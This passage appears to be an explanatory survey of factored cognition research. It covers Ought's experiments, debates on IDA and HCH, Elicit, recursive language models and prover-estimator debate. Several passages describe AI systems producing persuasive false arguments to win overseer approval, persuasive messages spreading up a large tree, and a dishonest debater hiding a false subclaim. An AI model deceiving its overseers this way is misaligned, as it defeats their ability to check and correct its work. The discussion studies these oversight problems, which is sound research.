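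Ought thought the clues to the activists' ages were too scattered for a short rebuttal. But Vishnevetsky refers to one member of the group as "team medic Doc" and later as "a Stanford-trained former aid worker". These two phrases fit easily into 200 characters and make it hard to believe that the activists are in high school. A better rebuttal might have prevented this error without any change to the rules.

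Tone is harder. In one review, a long paragraph tells how a decent woman named Ruth puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a man in a pickup truck who blows smoke at the traffic behind him, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. Ought found the paragraph positive as a whole, but no single sentence shows much about whether the film is good, so an expert who truthfully claims that the reviewer liked the film has nothing short to quote.

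Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. They might well help with scattered clues like the activists' ages, because each clue means something by itself and could have its own branch. It is less clear how they would help if the tone comes across only when someone reads the sentences together. The expert could add a subclaim that the reviewer describes Ruth's troubles with affection, but a judge who sees one incident at a time may be unable to check it. If every way of dividing the paragraph loses the tone, the difficulty is a limit of decomposition itself. Trees of depth 2 are too small to settle the question.

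The error counts provide little evidence of such a limit. Ought listed ambiguous or indirect evidence as a cause for six of the 12 rejected true claims. For five of those six, it also listed a mistake by the expert who built the tree or a root claim whose truth was unclear. For the sixth, indirect evidence was the only listed cause. Builders' mistakes, such as poorly defined or overly specific claims, contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

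Eight of the 21 errors also involved root claims whose truth was in doubt, even though an expert had been at least 90% sure of the answer. The judges may therefore have done somewhat better than their scores indicate, although some of their successes may have involved doubtful claims too. Having several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree would help. Ought had not yet tried any of its proposed remedies and could not be confident that they would work.

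### Weaknesses in the design

Ought gave several reasons not to generalise from the results. Each root claim and its tree were the work of the same person, an Ought employee who knew the purpose of the experiment and had been told to choose claims that depth-2 trees support best. The claims also stayed close to the text, so the results are weak evidence about claims that require longer chains of inference. Ought took the mixed scores as a sign that it hadn't simply picked convenient claims, but wanted future experimenters to choose claims independently of the trees.

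Untrained experts might also be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones, in which case judges could have succeeded by noticing which arguments were badly made. Ought recommended checking for this. A capable AI system trained to win its overseer's approval might produce much more convincing false arguments.

A judge of a root claim could see up to 600 characters at depth 2 and 400 at depth 1, although some of the extra text was an uninformative standard template. Despite this advantage, depth 2 didn't clearly outperform depth 1.

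The isolation was also incomplete, because the pool of participants was small and many people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought avoided such assignments where it could, asked participants whether earlier steps had given them extra context, and excluded their judgments if they said yes. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. Any remaining influence from earlier steps would have made the task less factored than Ought intended.

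Ought also hadn't preregistered the experiment, which would have meant committing to the analysis before seeing the data. It had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but the set-up had changed too much for it to be useful. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during the experiment.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive. Ought also called the analysis exploratory. It thought the judges' wide disagreement was a sign that the task was unclear to them, and suggested that a later experiment might start with something even simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

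## What the results implied for IDA

Stuhlmüller matched factored generation to IDA by imitation and factored evaluation to IDA by reinforcement learning. Either could fail even if the other worked.

If people can't do hard tasks by dividing them up, the tree's answers will be worse than a single expert's. In IDA by imitation, so will the answers of a model that copies the tree perfectly. Reinforcement learning could still work, because a model might find good answers by methods that nobody can break into steps, as long as the overseer can recognise that the answers are good.

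A failure of factored evaluation would do more damage, because a model that learns from an unreliable overseer's scores learns to produce whatever scores well, including persuasive mistakes. Stuhlmüller thought that falling back on imitation would probably leave IDA uncompetitive.

The two kinds of experiment overlap in practice because somebody has to decide how to split up an evaluation. The judges did this in the Pitchfork game by choosing questions, and the experts did it for them in the 2020 experiment.

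The 2020 results look more useful for training a model than for judging individual claims. Reinforcement learning can tolerate wrong verdicts if good answers score higher on average. With its best settings at depth 2, Ought's method accepted 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones, so if a model were rewarded for each accepted claim, a true claim would be rewarded about ten times as often as a false one. But Ought's staff wrote those false claims, whereas training would push a model towards false claims that judges accept.

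Shah thought weak results from small groups were little evidence against IDA. He didn't expect a few people to solve the hardest exercises in a textbook they hadn't read, at least not without extra techniques such as automating the decompositions. He thought the things Ought had been trying would support a case for safety if they worked, but their failure wouldn't rule out factored cognition.

### Wentworth's argument from organisations

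Wentworth drew a much harsher conclusion in a 2022 post, which he described as an uncharitable rant and not his considered view. He argued that the outcome had been predictable because people are bad at dividing up cognitive work, as organisations show. HCH consists of people, or of models that imitate people, so he concluded that it would be bad at this too.

To support the claim about organisations, Wentworth described a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but he expected them to produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert. He had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers. Companies have long had strong financial reasons to solve it, but they still have no general solution. Wentworth thought this was because people rarely find good interfaces, meaning ways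 to split a problem so that each side can ignore the other's details.

He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well. But IDA needs people to split almost every problem they meet, and he thought a single subproblem they can't split could ruin the attempt. This overstates the risk, because such a subproblem ruins the attempt only if every way of reaching the answer depends on it and it is too big for one person to solve without splitting it.

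Another commenter objected that large companies wouldn't hire so many people if dividing work weren't worthwhile. Wentworth replied that a hundred people get more done than one because they have a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition depends on whether they can do as well as an individual when none of them does a large share of the work.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a background in engineering projects, gave a more specific reason to distrust context limits. He wrote that ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with heavily overlapping knowledge. The best solution to a laser problem may be a different algorithm, and a chip problem may disappear once someone works out what the customer really needs. Byrnes expected a project to collapse if a hundred people, each spending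 a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. The fluid missing from the frog estimate is a small example of the same problem.

### Replies from Wei Dai and Shah

Wei Dai doubted that HCH would have the same problems as organisations. Economists' explanations of why firms and markets are inefficient generally assume that the participants want different things, whereas in HCH everyone works towards the same goal and there is no limit on the labour available for coordination. Like Wentworth, Wei Dai was sceptical of HCH, but thought Wentworth hadn't explained why shared goals and unlimited labour wouldn't be enough to prevent these problems.

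Wentworth answered that much of the difficulty comes from a lack of information. People who agree on a goal still need to find out whose work helped and what each option would require. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

Another commenter supported this with a story about a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The residents had spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends, until they agreed that everyone could do as they liked but would pay the house one dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease. Although they trusted each other to report honestly, the price still saved a great deal of negotiation, because each person could see from it how much a risk would harm the others.

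These examples are good evidence that shared goals aren't enough. They are weaker evidence about unlimited labour, since neither a startup nor a household can assign a thousand people to work out who needs to know what. An actual IDA system would have plenty of labour, but not an unlimited amount, because it would have only a finite number of training rounds in which to approximate HCH.

Shah thought the members of an IDA system could be better aligned with its purpose than employees are with their employer's. He imagined an AI with roughly human competence that tries to do its assigned task and lacks people's other desires. Wentworth asked why a model that imitates people would lack them. Shah acknowledged that producing a model without those desires might be the hard part, but considered this a separate question from whether large groups work well.

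Shah's argument about protocols persuaded Wentworth. An organisation has to teach its procedures to every employee, so elaborate procedures become expensive as it grows. In IDA, one model fills every position, so developers can design a sophisticated protocol once and reuse it everywhere. Wentworth said that if this was the decisive advantage, it should be central to proposals like HCH, and researchers should prioritise testing it on people. He credited Ought with some work of this kind. Ought's results are not very encouraging, since dozens of Pitchfork players failed to find a reliable protocol. However, none of Ought's groups had practised a good protocol for long.

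Shah also argued that after 100 rounds of IDA with two subquestions per question, the final model approximates a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents (roughly 10³⁰), which could use strategies that no human organisation can. Wentworth replied that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend almost any idea by hoping that the trend reverses at enormous scale. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if each larger group at least slightly outperforms the smaller one before it. Ought's comparison between depths was a small test of this, and it showed no clear improvement.

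### Persuasive messages in a large tree

A very large tree creates another danger, even if everyone in it means well. Wentworth imagined someone far down the tree who ignores the assigned subquestion and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next person passes it up, whether or not it is correct. People higher up have to choose among many such messages, and they pass on the most persuasive ones.

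Suppose each person asks two subquestions and the tree runs twenty levels below the original question, with about a million people at the bottom. A message from the bottom affects the final answer only if 20 readers in a row pass it on. This happens about once in a million times if each reader has a 50% chance of passing it on, but 36% of the time if the chance is 95%. With a million people writing replies, even a rare kind of message will appear somewhere, and messages that readers find hard to resist are far more likely than others to reach the top.

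Shah accepted that this could become a major problem, but knew of no strong evidence from real organisations that it is enough to make teams useless. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if people in the tree could run experiments, since a false message might then fail a test before it spread. Strict rules about replies would help too, because someone who can only return a number for the volume of a cell can't easily include an urgent plea. But many useful answers are arguments, and a rule against all arguments would exclude them.

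### Why Ought changed direction

In a comment on the 2020 results, Wei Dai asked whether they were Ought's last on factored cognition, since Ought had talked about further experiments and none had appeared. Dai also asked what this implied for alignment schemes that depend on the hypothesis.

In its August 2022 *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Ought explained that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism or implementing it correctly. It could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasting questions. When an experiment failed, Ought found it hard to tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings also seemed to Ought brittle and unlikely to hold in real use. Ought thought a product with actual users would give it a better basis for choosing tasks.

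Ought stopped its experiments without confirming the hypothesis or giving it up. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, since almost every failure had several plausible causes. For the same reason, more experiments of the same sort might not have settled much.

Wentworth recalled asking Christiano in 2019 what the plan was if the experiments failed, and Christiano answering that he would return to more foundational research. According to Wentworth, Christiano had mostly done so by 2022. Wentworth took this as a sign that the idea had failed, although a researcher can also change direction because results are unclear.

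### From GPT-2 to Elicit

Ought had started trying to automate its participants' work in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. It built a system for Complex Web Questions, a set of questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. The system split each question into subquestions, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

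Ought also trained GPT-2 to break down numerical estimates, including the one about the frog. The model could learn this only from data in a rigid format, which listed the quantity to estimate, the simpler quantities and the operation that combines them. Its steps matched those of human participants 15% of the time. The share of sensible steps was probably higher, because there is usually more than one good way to break down an estimate. Ought saw both results as weak initial evidence in favour of training language models to decompose.

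Ought's main project then became Elicit, an AI research assistant. *Elicit* (2022) described the tool as reviewing scientific literature by combining about ten subtasks, such as searching for papers, summarising abstracts and identifying randomised trials. Ought studied how experienced researchers reviewed literature and based the steps on their methods. It wanted to supervise the reasoning process instead of training one model end to end on finished reviews.

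To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, a system could check whether the participants and researchers knew who had received which treatment. This could lead to a question about placebos, and eventually to whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. A model can answer that last question without the larger context. Stuhlmüller wanted to keep that context out of such steps so that the written reasoning would have to contain everything the conclusion depends on. A model given the whole problem could reach its answer in some other way and write down steps it hadn't used.

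The individual steps were still unreliable. GPT-3 sometimes summarised an abstract with claims that the abstract didn't support. Stuhlmüller put the rate of misrepresentations after further training at about 10%, which he called unacceptable. Ought also recognised that it might use decomposition where a larger model would do better, and did not expect to avoid end-to-end training completely. Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users by August 2022, which shows that people found it useful. Its popularity is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because Ought's staff, who understood the whole task, had worked out most of the steps.

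### Experiments with models in place of people

Language models later became good enough to repeat small steps far more times than human volunteers could. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

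A separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose each move. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling answers for each step until one led every other by three votes. It discarded overlong or badly formatted answers as signs of unreliable reasoning. The system solved the puzzle without error.

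The voting made this possible. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right, s the number of steps and k the required lead. If all the wrong votes at a step go to the same wrong answer, the chance of completing the whole task is

P = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

Suppose the model makes one mistake in every 1,000 answers. Without voting, it has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

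The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. Both assumptions held well enough for moving disks, although one step took 18 rounds of voting. Ought's judges often shared the same mistake, so adding more judges wouldn't have helped in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the decomposition and the strategy, to test whether models can carry out instructions, not whether they can work out what to do. The steps were context-limited, but the result is about capability. Anyone can check a move against the rules, so the result doesn't show that weak judges can supervise an expert.

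Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, had the model decompose the task itself. Their system stores a long input outside the model and initially gives the model only basic information, such as the input's length and a short opening passage. The model then writes code to inspect parts of the input and to call other models on them. One test required comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 when it could use code but not call other models, 58.0 with one level of calls and 76.0 with three. Much of the gain came from code, and delegation added to it.

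More levels of calls didn't always help. On a related test, the open model Qwen3-Coder scored 48.0 with one level and 32.0 with three. It often made errors in its code, and a deeper tree had more places where they could occur.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of interdependent parts. In one version they gave the model hints about how to split the problems. These are the percentages it solved:

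| | Overall | Mathematics | Computer science | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| Recursive, own decomposition | 50.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive system did far better than the model alone at chess and far worse at mathematics and computer science. With hints, it did better in every subject. These results are unusually direct evidence that finding the steps can be harder than carrying them out. They come from one model and one benchmark, and newer models may need less help.

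The isolation was looser than in Ought's designs. The main model could look at any part of the input, although the system cut off long printouts. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a stricter arrangement, in which the running model sees only the text for its current subproblem and returns only an answer to the level above. This is very close to a workspace in Patchwork. Both projects test how well models solve problems, not whether an overseer can detect a deliberately misleading answer.

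*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with oversight through mathematical proof instead of experiment. In a simple recursive debate, debater A splits a problem into subproblems and answers each one. Debater B picks an answer to challenge, and the debate continues on that answer. If debater A is dishonest, it can choose the split so that exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater can feasibly find which one.

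For instance, suppose A claims that a large number is prime, and divides this into 100 claims, each saying that the number has no factor in a different range. The number is actually the product of two large primes, so the claim about the range containing the smaller one is false. B can quickly show that the number isn't prime, since there are fast tests that don't require finding a factor. But to say which claim is false, B would have to start factoring the number, which is much harder. An honest expert in Ought's Most Interesting Branch variant could get stuck in the same way when choosing the one branch to explore.

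In prover-estimator debate, A still supplies the decomposition, but B gives probabilities for the subclaims and doesn't have to find the false one. In the example, B could give each of the 100 claims a 99% chance of being true. Together, these estimates imply that about one claim is false, so the argument doesn't establish that the number is prime. The argument would have passed Ought's weakest-link rule, because each step passes on its own.

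The proof concerns how much computation the debaters need. It doesn't involve participants with limited context, and it doesn't show that people or models would give sensible probabilities for claims about a film review. In Ought's experiments with film reviews, judges disagreed widely even about single steps.
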